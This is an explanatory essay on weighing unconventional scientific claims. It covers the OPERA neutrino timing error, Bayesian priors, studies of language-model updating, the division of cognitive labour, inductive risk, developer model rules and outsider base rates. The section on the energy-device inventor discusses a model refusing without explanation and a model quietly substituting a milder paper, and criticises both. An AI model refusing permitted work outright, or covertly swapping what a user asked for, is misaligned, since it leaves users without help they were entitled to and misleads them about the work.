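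OPERA was a detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy. It recorded neutrinos, particles that pass easily through rock, in a beam sent from the CERN laboratory near Geneva, about 730 kilometres away. In *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector*, Adam, Agafonova and colleagues (2011) analysed 16,111 neutrino events recorded over three years. The neutrinos seemed to arrive 60.7 nanoseconds earlier than light would have, on a journey of about 2.4 milliseconds. The statistical uncertainty was 6.9 nanoseconds, and the systematic uncertainty, from the clocks and other equipment, was 7.4. With both uncertainties combined, the difference from light's arrival time was six standard deviations from zero.

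The team had taken great care. It had measured the distance to within 20 centimetres, and the Swiss and German metrology institutes had checked the link between the clocks at the two sites. The team also kept the analysis blind by not looking at the final answer until it had calibrated all the timing equipment.

Random variation produces a six-sigma excess about once in a billion tries, but that figure leaves out faults nobody has thought of. If even one such experiment in 100 has an undiscovered fault that could produce the excess, the likelihood ratio is at most 100. If the prior probability of faster-than-light neutrinos is one in a million, the excess would raise that probability to at most about 1 in 10,000.

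Earlier evidence justified a low prior. In 1987, observations of neutrinos from an exploding star showed that they travelled at the speed of light to within two parts in a billion. OPERA's excess was about 25 parts in a million, more than ten thousand times larger. The star's neutrinos had much lower energies, so the excess might have grown with energy, but Adam and colleagues found no sign of this when they compared their own lower-energy and higher-energy events.

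The OPERA physicists reported that they could not explain why neutrinos appeared to travel faster than light. They declined to interpret the result and planned to keep looking for errors. In *OPERA experiment reports anomaly in flight time of neutrinos*, CERN called a change to Einstein's theory unlikely and asked for independent measurements. Live Science's *Loose Cable Explains Faulty 'Faster-than-light' Neutrino Result* describes the physicists as confident in their set-up but suspicious of the result.

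In November 2011 the team repeated the measurement with pulses only three nanoseconds long, which showed more precisely when each neutrino had left CERN. About 20 neutrinos appeared to arrive as early as those in the first measurement. This ruled out one possible error, but the new test still relied on OPERA's clock.

The fault was in the link to that clock, an 8.3-kilometre optical fibre that carried the time signal from the surface to the detector. In the corrected version of their paper, Adam and colleagues report that in December they found the signal arriving 73.2 nanoseconds later than in 2006 and 2007. By mid-February they had traced the delay to a poorly connected optical cable. Too little light reached the receiver, which responded late, so the detector's clock ran behind and the neutrinos were recorded as early. The team also found an oscillator that ran slightly fast, which partly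 offset the error.

Cosmic-ray particles showed how long the cable had been loose. Some crossed OPERA and then another detector, LVD, about 160 metres away. The difference between the two recorded times jumped in August 2008 and jumped back in December 2011, when the team fixed the connection. The fault had therefore affected all the data behind the announcement. After corrections, the early arrival shrank to 6.5 nanoseconds, less than its uncertainty.

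In March 2012 CERN announced that ICARUS, a neighbouring experiment with its own timing system, had measured seven neutrinos, all travelling at a speed consistent with that of light. Those seven were better evidence about the suspected fault than OPERA's 16,111, because a loose cable in OPERA could not have affected them. By June four experiments had found speeds consistent with that of light. Sergio Bertolucci, CERN's research director, said this result was "what we all expected deep down".

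### Where priors come from

A judge can use Bayes' rule to revise a prior but not to choose the starting one. Two judges might read the same report, with *e* at 1 in 100, but start from priors of 1 in 100 and 1 in a million. The first could end up at about 50 per cent and the second at no more than 1 in 10,000, without either making an arithmetic mistake.

A base rate can help when there are enough similar claims to count. For other cases, Jaynes used the statistician I. J. Good's method of imagining evidence and asking how much of it would be needed to take the claim seriously. Suppose someone claims to read minds and has to guess a number between one and ten. Each correct guess is ten times as probable if the claim is true as it is by luck. If a listener would need ten correct guesses in a row to consider mind reading as likely as luck, their prior odds for it are about one to ten billion.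 The listener has to imagine that cheating is impossible, or the answer will mix doubts about telepathy with doubts about the test.

Judges who disagree about a prior can still agree about a likelihood ratio. A model can tell the biologist, without insisting on a particular prior, that a successful repeat should multiply the odds by about 50. If further checks reduce *e* to one in a billion, even a judge who started at one in a million can reach a probability of 99.9 per cent.

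But more data of the same kind may not bring people to agree. Someone who gives telepathy a prior of 1 in 100 and deception 1 in 1,000 will be about 91 per cent sure of telepathy after seeing Stewart's score, while Jaynes's probability for telepathy is still tiny. Both have followed Bayes' rule, and they now need a test that excludes cheating. Jaynes concluded that people can tell the truth and be disbelieved by listeners who are reasoning correctly.

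### Theories nobody has thought of

Calculating *e* requires the probability of the evidence if the claim is false, but a claim can be false in ways nobody has imagined. Nineteenth-century astronomers proposed the planet Vulcan to explain Mercury's path. They could not work out how well general relativity fitted the observations, because Einstein had not yet developed it. Comparing only the known explanations could have made them nearly certain of a planet that didn't exist.

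Bayesians usually reply that a judge should reserve some probability for "something else". The OPERA physicists did this informally when they kept looking for unknown faults despite a six-sigma result. Nobody can calculate how well an unspecified theory predicts the data, so the reserved probability is a guess, but guessing is still better than reserving nothing. If every explanation under consideration makes the evidence very improbable, the judge should suspect that the right one is missing.

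New theories raise a related problem, which the philosopher Clark Glymour pointed out in 1980. Astronomers had known about Mercury's odd motion for more than fifty years when Einstein explained it in 1915. They were already certain of the observation, so they had nothing new to update on, yet it was strong evidence for his theory. One reply is to redo the calculation as if the theory had been under consideration before anyone observed the odd motion.

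When a user's new theory matches a known result, a model should check whether the user adjusted the theory to fit. Einstein's equations gave the right figure for the precession of Mercury's orbit without any number chosen to match it. A theory with several adjustable numbers could have matched many different orbits, so matching the real one is weaker evidence for it.

### When a low prior becomes dogma

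No evidence can raise a prior of zero, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. Few people admit to such a prior, but it is easy to have one in practice. A sceptic can answer every successful check by proposing another error or a larger fraud, which raises *e* each time the evidence should have lowered it.

Even an honest low prior can be badly wrong. Hume described an Indian prince who had lived only where it was warm and refused to believe the first reports of frost. Hume thought the prince reasoned correctly, since such an unfamiliar event needed very strong testimony. Jaynes's example is meteorites, which educated people in Laplace's youth dismissed as folklore because stones falling from the sky seemed to defy mechanics. After meteorites fell at L'Aigle in France in 1803, Jean-Baptiste Biot and other scientists studied the fragments, and the sceptics, including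 Laplace, changed their minds.

Laplace changed his mind, so his low prior was not a dogma. A judge can test for dogma by choosing *e*, and the checks that would lower it, before the results come in. A judge who starts at 1 in 10,000 and agrees that three independent laboratories would each be wrong one time in 100 has to accept a probability near 99 per cent if all three confirm the claim. Someone who still refuses to accept it should say which of those numbers was wrong. The sceptic's explanation should also be testable where possible, as the cable explanation was in the OPERA case.

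The same caution applies to welcome results. If the CXCL10 reading had matched the textbook, probably nobody would have asked about swapped labels, though a swap could just as easily make a surprising result look expected. A model that raises *e* only for unconventional claims counts the prior twice.

### Whether models update as the rule requires

A model can recite Bayes' rule without following it. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) tested GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o, two older OpenAI models, on science, trivia and arithmetic questions. They asked each question with no supporting text and then with various kinds of text, and recorded the model's answer and stated confidence. Correct evidence should raise confidence, conflicting evidence should lower it, and irrelevant text should leave it unchanged. The following are GPT-4o's averages on 200 science questions.

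| Text supplied with the question | Stated confidence | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 73% |
| Correct explanation | 98.6% | 91.5% |
| Correct explanation plus some contradictory sentences | 97.7% | 90.5% |
| Conflicting explanation | 87.5% | 67.5% |
| Explanation of something else | 86.1% | 70% |

GPT-4o responded sensibly to correct and conflicting explanations, but irrelevant text reduced its confidence more than conflicting explanations did. On arithmetic, conflicting explanations raised GPT-3.5-turbo's confidence from 74 to 93 per cent while its accuracy fell from 7.8 to 2.3 per cent.

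That result is less clear than it looks, because Kim and colleagues measured the model's confidence in whatever answer it gave, and the text could change that answer. A model that adopted a false solution's answer might have been updating properly, but on a source it should not have relied on.

Researchers also tested whether models distinguish strong evidence from weak. Both passages in each pair contained the right answer, but one came from a better source, was more detailed or more recent, or described a controlled experiment. The models' stated confidence was higher after the stronger passages, but in some comparisons their accuracy was higher after the less credible or less detailed one. Their confidence was therefore a poor guide to whether they had used the information well.

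Igoe and colleagues made the test cleaner by keeping the hypothesis fixed. Their 96,000 hypotheses come from real biological data, and a typical one is that a certain drug raises a certain gene's activity in one line of cancer cells. The model gives a probability that the hypothesis is true, then revises it as it reads up to 16 related experimental results, which never include the one that settles the question.

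Each model's score was the average squared difference between its stated probabilities and the outcomes, counted as 1 for true and 0 for false, so lower is better. Half the hypotheses were true, and answering 50 per cent every time would score 0.25. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol both did worse, scoring 0.277 and 0.288. But given one true and one false hypothesis, both would assign the true one a higher probability about three times in four.

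The models' probabilities were too low overall. This may partly reflect sensible priors, since only about 9 per cent of measurements in the original drug data showed a significant effect. But telling the models to start from 50 per cent improved their calibration only modestly and made them worse at ranking the hypotheses.

Igoe and colleagues also compared the weight a model gave each result with the weight the outcomes justified. Every model overreacted on average. The worst was Qwen3, a smaller open model, when it answered without reasoning first. Where it multiplied the odds by 100, the outcomes justified a factor of only about 1.8. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol overreacted less. Some of the measured overreaction is random variation in the models' answers, which this method counts as updating. The models also weighed some evidence wrongly. Claude Opus 5, for instance, gave too much weight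 to summaries of a drug's effect on all genes compared with measurements of the gene in question.

Training helped considerably. Igoe and colleagues rewarded Qwen3 for probabilities close to the outcomes, and one of the resulting models, called Ibis0, updated by nearly the right amount. Its forecasts scored 0.193. However, the experimental results in this test came from genuine databases, so no model had to consider whether someone had invented the data or used faulty equipment.

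The improvement also carried over only partly to unfamiliar subjects. A version of the model trained on two of the three areas of biology and tested on the third was still much better calibrated than Qwen3, but it was no better at telling which hypotheses were true. A model trained this way might be suitably unsure about new theories of gravity and still have little ability to tell which are more likely to be true.

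## Helping to test a claim without believing it

An AI that cannot judge which of two new theories of gravity is more likely to be true can still help test them. It can work out what each theory predicts, look for an existing measurement that bears on the prediction, or write code to analyse new data. On this view, a research assistant should first consider whether a claim is worth testing, and a claim can be worth testing even if it is probably false.

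### Accepting and pursuing

Larry Laudan distinguished accepting a theory from pursuing it in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977). Accepting a theory means treating it as true, as doctors treat the germ theory of infection when they prescribe an antibiotic, while pursuing a theory means working on it. Laudan noticed that scientists often start work on a theory long before it has done as well as its rivals, and sometimes work on two theories that contradict each other. If people could reasonably work only on theories they accepted, nobody could reasonably develop a new one, because a new theory nearly always starts with fewer successes than the old one.

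Laudan proposed separate rules for accepting a theory and for pursuing it. Scientists should accept the theory that has solved the most important problems, but they may pursue any theory that is making progress faster than its rivals. His example was John Dalton's atomic theory. In the early nineteenth century, most chemists explained reactions by the affinities between substances, and they had far more results than Dalton did. But his theory soon gave a striking prediction about the proportions in which elements combine. For example, a given weight of carbon combines with exactly twice as much oxygen in carbon dioxide as in carbon monoxide. Chemists therefore had good reason to pursue Dalton's theory before they had enough reason to accept it.

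A rate of progress takes time to measure, so Laudan's rule, like Lakatos's test, is no help with a CXCL10 reading from yesterday. Charles Sanders Peirce's advice from around 1900 does apply to new claims. He argued that scientists should give priority to a hypothesis that is easy to test, even an unlikely one, because they can quickly get it out of the way. Will Fleisher, in *Pursuit and Inquisitive Reasons* (2022), calls such considerations inquisitive reasons, meaning reasons to think that working on an idea would help an inquiry succeed. They need not be evidence that the idea is true. For example, a precise prediction is a reason to test a theory of gravity, but it doesn't make the theory more probable.

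In *Rationality and Irrationality in the History of Continental Drift* (2012), Dunja Šešelja and Erik Weber applied the distinction and concluded that drift was already worth pursuing in the first half of the twentieth century, decades before most geologists accepted it. The Carnegie Institution of Washington pursued the idea without waiting for agreement, paying in 1923 for Alexander du Toit to travel to South America and compare its rocks with those of South Africa.

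### Why a field needs unlikely ideas

In *Against Method* (1975), Paul Feyerabend argued for pursuing ideas that contradict well-supported theories, because some evidence against a theory stays hidden until somebody develops a rival. His main example is a kind of perpetual motion, the constant jiggling of a tiny particle suspended in water. The particle gets its motion from the water's heat, which the second law of thermodynamics, as physicists first understood it, forbids. Yet nobody could have refuted the law by watching the particle and measuring the heat it took up, because the instruments would have fluctuated as much as the particle did. The refutation came from the rival kinetic theory, which treats heat as the motion of molecules. Einstein used it to calculate how far such particles should wander, and Jean Perrin's measurements agreed.

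Physicists kept the second law in a statistical form, and the particle creates no energy, so the episode does not support the generator inventor's claim. Feyerabend, though famous for the slogan "anything goes", did not think every dissenter deserved the same respect. In a 1964 essay he wrote that a crank defends an idea in its original form and ignores the cases that favour the other side, whereas a respectable thinker may start from an equally strange idea but then studies the objections.

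Feyerabend's argument gives no indication of how many people should work on unlikely ideas. Philip Kitcher offered a way to calculate it in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990). Suppose *N* scientists want to solve a problem and can choose between two methods, at most one of which will work. If *n* of them choose the first, the community's chance of success is

*p*₁(*n*) + *p*₂(*N* − *n*)

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ give each method's chance of success for a given number of workers. Extra workers help less and less as a method becomes crowded, so it can pay to move some of them to the less promising method.

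In a hypothetical case, twelve laboratories each work on one of two methods. If *n* laboratories work on the better method, it succeeds with probability 0.6 × *n*/(*n* + 2). The worse method is half as likely to succeed with the same number of laboratories.

| Laboratories on the better method | Laboratories on the worse method | Chance that somebody succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 51% |
| 9 | 3 | 67% |
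| 7 | 5 | 68% |

If each laboratory picks the method more likely to work, all twelve choose the same one and the community does worst. Kitcher pointed out that vanity can help. If the laboratories want the prize for being first, and all those using the successful method have an equal chance of winning it, some will move to the less crowded method to improve their odds. With these numbers, nine laboratories stay with the more likely method and three use the other, which is close to the best split, and none of the three has to believe that its method is the better one.

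Kevin Zollman examined how sharing results affects this diversity in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) and *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010). His simulated scientists choose between two options, such as two treatments, one of which is slightly better. Each scientist tries the option that currently looks better, then updates on the outcomes and on the results of the colleagues it is connected to. Communities in which everyone saw all the results reached a conclusion faster but settled on the worse option more often than communities in which each scientist saw only a few colleagues' results.

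Suppose an old treatment cures half of all patients and a new one cures 55 per cent. Four groups each try the new treatment on ten patients and will drop it if fewer than half recover. If they pool their results, there is a 21 per cent chance that fewer than 20 of the 40 patients recover. All four groups then drop the better treatment, and nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake. If each group looks only at its own patients, it has a 26 per cent chance of dropping the treatment, but the chance that all four do so is only about one in 200. The drawback of judging separately is that a worse treatment also stays in use longer.

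Zollman's 2010 paper also found that scientists can keep an option under study by starting with strong opinions and giving them up slowly. But a community that was both stubborn and poorly connected did badly, because its members could disagree for a very long time.

Later work narrowed the result considerably. In *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017), Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor reran the model with many different settings. They found that limited sharing helped only when the problem was hard, meaning that there were few scientists, little data in each round and hardly any difference between the options. In *Robustness and Idealization in Agent-Based Models of Scientific Interaction* (2020), Daniel Frey and Šešelja changed some of Zollman's simplifying assumptions and found that the effect of connectedness depended heavily on the details. Winter Mason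 and Duncan Watts ran an experiment for *Collaborative Learning in Networks* (2012) in which groups of 16 people solved a search problem online. Contrary to Zollman's result, the groups whose networks spread information quickly did better.

So these simulations make a better case against everyone giving up on an idea at once than for hiding results, which they do little to support. A widely used model could cause everyone to give up at once. If all twelve laboratories ask it which method is more promising, it can give them all the same correct answer and leave the field with a 51 per cent chance instead of 68. *Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content* (2024), by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, reports an experiment in which people who got story ideas from a model wrote stories that readers rated more highly but that resembled one another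 more. The experiment tested fiction rather than research, but a similar effect on hypotheses would be worrying.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, says that Claude talks to so many people at once that nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. It asks Claude to favour approaches that help people weigh evidence for themselves and to avoid "a homogenization of views". A model can do this without pretending to be undecided. It can tell a laboratory that the second method is less likely to work, add that few others are trying it, and help with it anyway.

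### When a test is worth the hours

Suppose someone proposes an unconventional way to prepare laboratory samples. The probability that it works is 1 in 1,000, but if it does, it will save 100,000 hours of labour. The expected saving is

1/1,000 × 100,000 hours = 100 hours

A test that takes 20 hours is therefore worth doing, even though it will almost certainly fail. It would be worth doing if the probability that the method works were anything above 1 in 5,000. If the test would miss a working method half the time, the expected saving falls to 50 hours, which is still more than the 20 hours the test takes.

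Deciding whether to test a claim still requires weighing the evidence, because this calculation needs a probability. A probability of 1 in 1,000 is enough to decide whether to believe the claim, but the decision to test it also depends on what the test costs and what a success would be worth.

The method becomes unreliable when the probability is tiny and the promised benefit enormous. With a prior of one in a billion, a generator that would save 100,000 hours justifies about a third of a second of testing. If the inventor replies that free energy would save the world a trillion hours, the same arithmetic justifies 1,000 hours of testing. Any inventor can name a large benefit, and nobody can tell a probability of one in a billion from one in a trillion, so the product of the two means very little. It is more useful to look for a quicker test, which extreme claims often allow because large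 effects are easier to detect than small ones.

Publishing differs from testing because it uses other people's time. Suppose a model helps test 1,000 claims like the one about samples. The tests take 20,000 hours in total, and on average one claim works and saves 100,000 hours. If the model also turns every claim into a finished paper, three referees spend five hours on each, and 200 other people spend half an hour deciding whether to trust it. That is 115 hours per paper, or 115,000 hours in total, which is more than the working claim saves. Readers may not get that benefit either, since the other 999 papers are wrong and look just as professional.

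If the model writes up only the claims that pass their tests, and a test wrongly passes one false claim in 100, about ten false claims get through along with the true one. Readers then spend roughly 1,300 hours on the eleven papers. The failed tests can go into a public list, one line each, so that nobody repeats them.

These numbers are invented, but the difference doesn't depend on them much. A person who tests a claim chooses to spend the time, but referees and moderators have to deal with whatever arrives. ArXiv limited submissions to two a month in response to that burden. A research agent told to produce a paper supporting a claim skips the step that would have prevented most of the papers.

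### How much evidence is enough

A user eventually has to act on a claim or leave it alone, and how much evidence they need depends on what would happen if they were wrong. Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that no evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, which depends on how serious a mistake would be. People want much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

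If *a* is the harm from accepting the claim when it is false, and *b* the harm from rejecting it when it is true, acting on the claim does less expected harm when

probability that the claim is true > *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*)

Suppose a user has made a migraine drug at home and asks whether to take it. If poisoning would be 999 times as bad as going without the drug, the probability that it is safe and effective needs to be at least 99.9 per cent to justify taking it. Another user asks whether to spend an afternoon exploring the consequences of a conjecture about prime numbers. Wasting the afternoon is about as bad as missing an interesting one, so a probability of 50 per cent is enough. The threshold would be far higher if a bank planned to base its encryption on the same conjecture.

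The drug also shows that testing can be harmful. Someone who swallows it to see what happens is acting as if it were safe. A model can help plan a chemical analysis or suggest a laboratory that does one, but it should apply the higher threshold to a trial on the user's own body. A patient with a fatal illness and no other treatment has more to lose from rejecting a drug that works. This raises *b* and lowers the threshold, but it doesn't make the drug more likely to work.

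Richard Jeffrey objected in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists need not accept anything. They can report a probability and let others decide what to do with it, since the same vaccine might be given to children or to pet monkeys, and the two uses call for different amounts of evidence. That is good advice for a model, which seldom knows everything its answer will be used for. But Rudner had anticipated this objection and answered that a scientist who reports a probability has already accepted that the probability is correct.

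Heather Douglas strengthened Rudner's side in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) by looking at choices scientists make before they assign any probability. In research on dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals, pathologists counted different numbers of tumours on the same slides of rat livers. A pathologist who most wants to avoid missing a carcinogen has reason to call a borderline growth malignant, and one who fears needless regulation has reason not to. A model that analyses the CXCL10 data makes a similar choice when it decides whether to exclude a well in which many cells had died. It can reduce the problem by reporting the result with and without that well.

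### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish rules that bear on unconventional claims. Anthropic's constitution dates from January 2026. OpenAI reorganized its equivalent, the Model Spec, around five values on 29 October 2026, as described in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Two of them matter most here. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about what the model is unsure of, and facilitating human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

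Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new Model Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. The old version, which OpenAI (2025) published in October, has detailed rules on the points where a judge of unconventional claims needs guidance.

| | Claude's constitution (January 2026) | OpenAI's Model Spec (October 2025 version) |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreeing with experts | Disagree when there is good reason; let confidence follow the evidence even where official scientific bodies differ | Emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support; give views attention in proportion to their acceptance and evidence |
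| Speculative ideas | Engage with them critically | Avoid no topic merely because it is controversial; say when a theory has no supporting evidence, but without blanket condemnation |
| Empty validation | Avoid it, along with white lies and deliberately vague answers | Be a "firm sounding board"; do not change factual answers to suit the user's opinion |

The two companies are closest on validation and differ more on experts. Expert acceptance and evidence usually go together, so a model that follows OpenAI's wording will seldom have to choose between them. But on the day the faster algorithm for 3-SAT appeared in October 2026, the evidence was a machine-checked proof and most specialists had not yet heard of it. OpenAI's 2025 wording does not rank the two in such a case, while Askell and colleagues clearly put the evidence first. Their rule is harder to follow, because the model has to recognise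 a good reason. The models that Igoe and colleagues tested gave too much weight to new results on average, and a model with that fault will overestimate how often it has good reason to disagree.

The hardest case for both sets of rules is a user who wants a paper for a claim that the model thinks is false. Askell and colleagues distinguish sincere assertions from performative ones, which both sides know don't express the speaker's own view, so Claude can write a persuasive essay without lying. But readers of a paper about the generator would not know that its author was only performing. The constitution's honesty rules cover Claude's own assertions, so whether Claude should help with such a paper depends on the rules about harm, which include a rule against producing deceptive documents. Claude may also explain what tarot cards mean without discussing whether they predict anything, but Askell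 and colleagues want more care with alternative medicine because of the rules about harm.

OpenAI's 2025 guidance covered the paper's readers more directly, by telling its models not to mislead third parties through false statements or important omissions. But a user could override this default with an explicit instruction, and the inventor might try to do so by asking for a paper that doesn't mention conservation of energy.

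Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's document have obvious answers and so are little help with difficult cases. He also regrets that OpenAI cut back its instruction to be curious, which it had classed as a matter of style. Curiosity also affects the substance of a response to an unconventional claim, because a curious assistant is more likely to ask how the inventor measured the output.

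Written rules do not guarantee that a model will follow them. Anthropic uses the constitution to generate training conversations and to rank possible responses, but warns that Claude will not always behave as it describes. OpenAI gave a similar warning about its own models in 2025.

### Four responses to the energy device

Suppose the inventor's generator takes in 100 watts and, by the inventor's measurements, puts out 120. The user asks for a paper with experiments and figures.

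The model could refuse, which takes seconds and spares referees one false paper, but the inventor learns nothing and can ask another model. Askell and colleagues tell Claude never to treat an unhelpful answer as automatically safe. An unexplained refusal would also look the same to someone whose surprising measurement was real.

Correcting the claim is better. The model can say that the device almost certainly does not produce extra energy, because that would contradict conservation of energy, and then look for the mistake. The meter is a common source of error. With alternating current, the voltage and current can peak at different times, and multiplying the two readings then overstates the power. An apparent output of 120 watts could really be 84. However, the inventor may not believe this explanation, and the meter still reads 120.

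The model could also offer a different document, such as a report of an unexplained discrepancy with a full description of the instruments. This is honest if the model tells the user about the change. Writing the milder paper without telling the user would be the kind of mistake OpenAI warns about in its revised rules, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, where a model "privately decides" what someone really wants.

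The last option is to design a test. If the machine puts out 20 watts more than it takes in, it can supply its own input and light a small lamp with the rest. The inventor connects it that way, unplugs it from the wall and leaves it running. A hidden or forgotten battery could also keep the lamp lit, so the model calculates how long one could last. If the device weighs five kilograms and all of it were lithium-ion battery, it would store about 1,250 watt-hours, enough to supply 20 watts for about 62 hours. The test therefore runs for a week, well beyond that limit. Before starting, the inventor writes down what it will mean if the lamp goes out.

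This plan takes the model a few minutes and the inventor a week, most of it waiting. If the lamp goes out, as expected, the result could still keep an inventor who has already worked on the machine for twenty years from spending more time on it. If the lamp is still burning after a week, that would justify asking a laboratory to spend 20 hours looking for another power source, though it would not yet prove that the device creates energy.

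The model can combine these responses by giving its honest estimate, explaining the likely fault in the meter and supplying the test plan, while declining to write up experiments that nobody has run. If the lamp goes out on the third day, a one-page note of the set-up and running time will be enough to record the result.

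## How often outsiders turn out to be right

Whether a claim is worth 20 hours of testing depends on how likely it is to be right, and the obvious guide is how often similar claims have been right. When the claim comes from an outsider, someone who works outside its field, people often cite famous examples instead of a count.

Lipton (2010), in *Can Amateurs Solve P=NP*, collected such names for mathematics. One is Oliver Heaviside, who in the 1880s developed a way to solve linear differential equations. It gave correct answers, but professional mathematicians disliked the liberties he took, and only much later did Thomas Bromwich find a sound justification. Another is William Shanks, who published π to 707 decimal places in 1873. (The last 180 were wrong, and nobody noticed until the 1940s.)

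These examples show that outsiders can do valuable work, but not how often they are right, because nobody has counted the outsiders who were wrong. The same fifty successes could come from 500 claims, a success rate of 10 per cent, or from five million, a rate of one in 100,000.

Inventors who compare themselves to Galileo make a related mistake. Suppose people ridiculed 40 of the 50 outsiders who were right and 45,000 of the 50,000 who were wrong. Then 80 per cent of the outsiders who were right faced ridicule, but fewer than one in a thousand of those who faced ridicule were right.

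### Counting the failures

For a few famous problems, someone has kept a list of failed attempts. Woeginger's list, *The P-versus-NP page*, had 116 numbered entries when he last revised it in September 2016. It had 43 when Schneier (2008), in *P = NP?*, advised readers to ignore all such papers. None of them settled the question. Some conclude that P equals NP, others that it doesn't, and a few that nobody can prove it either way, so they could not all have been right. The list includes claimed proofs of both answers by the same author, dated about eight months apart.

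The figure of 116 is a rough count of claims. Some entries cover several papers, at least one makes no claim to settle the question, and Woeginger could list only the papers he or his correspondents came across. Not all the papers are by amateurs. Some are by university academics, one is by a researcher at a Toyota laboratory, and one is by a third-year undergraduate.

Fermat's Last Theorem attracted far more attempts. It states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *x*ⁿ + *y*ⁿ = *z*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2, so anyone with some school algebra can understand it. In 1908 the Göttingen Academy of Sciences announced a prize of 100,000 marks, left by Paul Wolfskehl in his will, for a proof. Within a year more than 620 people had claimed to have one, according to Times Higher Education. MacTutor's *27th June* puts the eventual number of attempts in the thousands. Andrew Wiles, a professor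 at Princeton, collected the prize in 1997.

Eminent mathematicians also got Fermat's theorem wrong. Ferdinand Lindemann became famous in 1882 for a proof about π that showed nobody can square the circle with ruler and compass. Between 1901 and 1909 he published four attempted proofs of the theorem, all mistaken.

Underwood Dudley, a retired mathematician, collected attempts to divide any given angle into three equal parts with only a straightedge and compass. The Mathematical Association of America (MAA, 2009) reports that he had more than 200, including one whose author had spent over 12,000 hours on it. Pierre Wantzel proved in 1837 that the task is impossible, so the success rate is zero however many people try. The perpetual motion generator is a similar case, but conservation of energy rests on experiments instead of a proof, so the probability that the generator works should stay slightly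 above zero.

### Estimating a rate after no successes

If none of 116 claims was right, the underlying rate could still be above zero. Suppose each claim independently had a probability *p* of being right. The probability that all 116 would fail is

(1 − *p*)¹¹⁶

This equals 5 per cent when *p* is about 2.5 per cent, so a rate much above that would be hard to reconcile with the list. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of failures. For the 620 claims in the Wolfskehl prize's first year, the limit is about 0.5 per cent. If amateurs eventually sent in 3,000 wrong proofs and no correct one, it would be 0.1 per cent.

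An upper limit isn't a best estimate. One way to get an estimate is Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record:

(0 + 1) ÷ (116 + 2) = 1/118, or about 0.85 per cent

That is probably too generous, because the rule starts by treating every rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely, which means expecting half of all such proofs to be right. A more sceptical judge might start from an imaginary record of one success in 1,000 claims. Adding the 116 failures would lower that estimate only to one in 1,116. The list therefore rules out a high rate but is too short to show whether the rate is one in a thousand or one in a million. A prior of 1 in 10,000 for the user's forty-page manuscript is compatible with the list, but choosing that number needs other evidence, such as how hard specialists have found the problem.

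The calculation also assumes that the claims fail independently, and many don't. Several entries on Woeginger's list try to turn a hard problem, such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities, into a linear program, a type of problem computers can solve quickly. In 1988 Mihalis Yannakakis proved that symmetric programs of this kind must be exponentially large. This ruled out the earliest entry's approach and any others built the same way. If the 116 entries amount to only 60 independent attempts, the upper limit rises to 5 per cent.

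Any list of attempts on an open problem shows no successes, whoever made them, because the problem stays open only as long as every attempt fails. Professional theorists have not settled P versus NP either. Such a list is good evidence about the next claim to have solved that problem, but poor evidence about an amateur's chances with an easier one.

### Outsiders who win science contests

The best-known evidence in favour of outsiders comes from InnoCentive, a website where companies post research problems and offer prizes for solutions. In *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, Jeppesen and Lakhani (2009) studied 166 problems from 26 companies. The companies' own scientists had failed to solve most of them, in some cases after years of trying. Anyone could enter, and the companies judged the entries without knowing who had sent them.

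The "over 12,000 scientists" often cited from the study are people who opened a full problem statement. Only 993 submitted anything. The companies declared 49 of the problems solved and awarded prizes to 75 entries from 59 people. Each problem drew 9.9 entries on average, or roughly 1,640 in total, so about one entry in 22 won.

| Claims | Number | Successes | Who made them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries on Woeginger's list, to 2016 | 116 | 0 | Academics, students, engineers and amateurs |
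| Wolfskehl prize, first year | More than 620 | 0 | Largely amateurs |
| Angle trisections collected by Dudley | More than 200 | 0, and none possible | Largely amateurs |
| InnoCentive entries | About 1,640 | 75 | Mostly people with advanced degrees |

To find out whether outsiders did better, Jeppesen and Lakhani surveyed everyone who had submitted a solution. They received 320 complete replies, 39 of them from winners. Respondents rated how far the problem lay from their own expertise, from 1 (inside their field) to 7 (outside it). The average rating was 2.9, so most respondents were working fairly close to their own field. Each additional point was associated with 3.3 per cent higher odds of winning (standard error 1.7). When the analysis excluded people who had worked in teams, the relationship was no longer statistically significant.

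Jeppesen and Lakhani also looked at women, whom they regarded as socially marginal in science even within their own fields. Among survey respondents, 22 per cent of the women and 11 per cent of the men had won. The gap was much smaller among all 993 entrants, with 8.0 per cent of women (9 of 113) and 5.7 per cent of men (50 of 880) winning. In any case, a female chemist who solves a chemistry problem isn't an outsider in the sense that matters for base rates.

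Most of the entrants had research training. In the survey, 65 per cent had a PhD and another 19 per cent had some other advanced degree. One company could not work out the significance of a pathology it had seen in its research, even after consulting toxicologists. A protein crystallographer who was new to toxicology solved the problem with methods that were routine in her own field but that the toxicologists lacked. Nearly three quarters of the winners based their entries at least partly on solutions that they or others had already developed.

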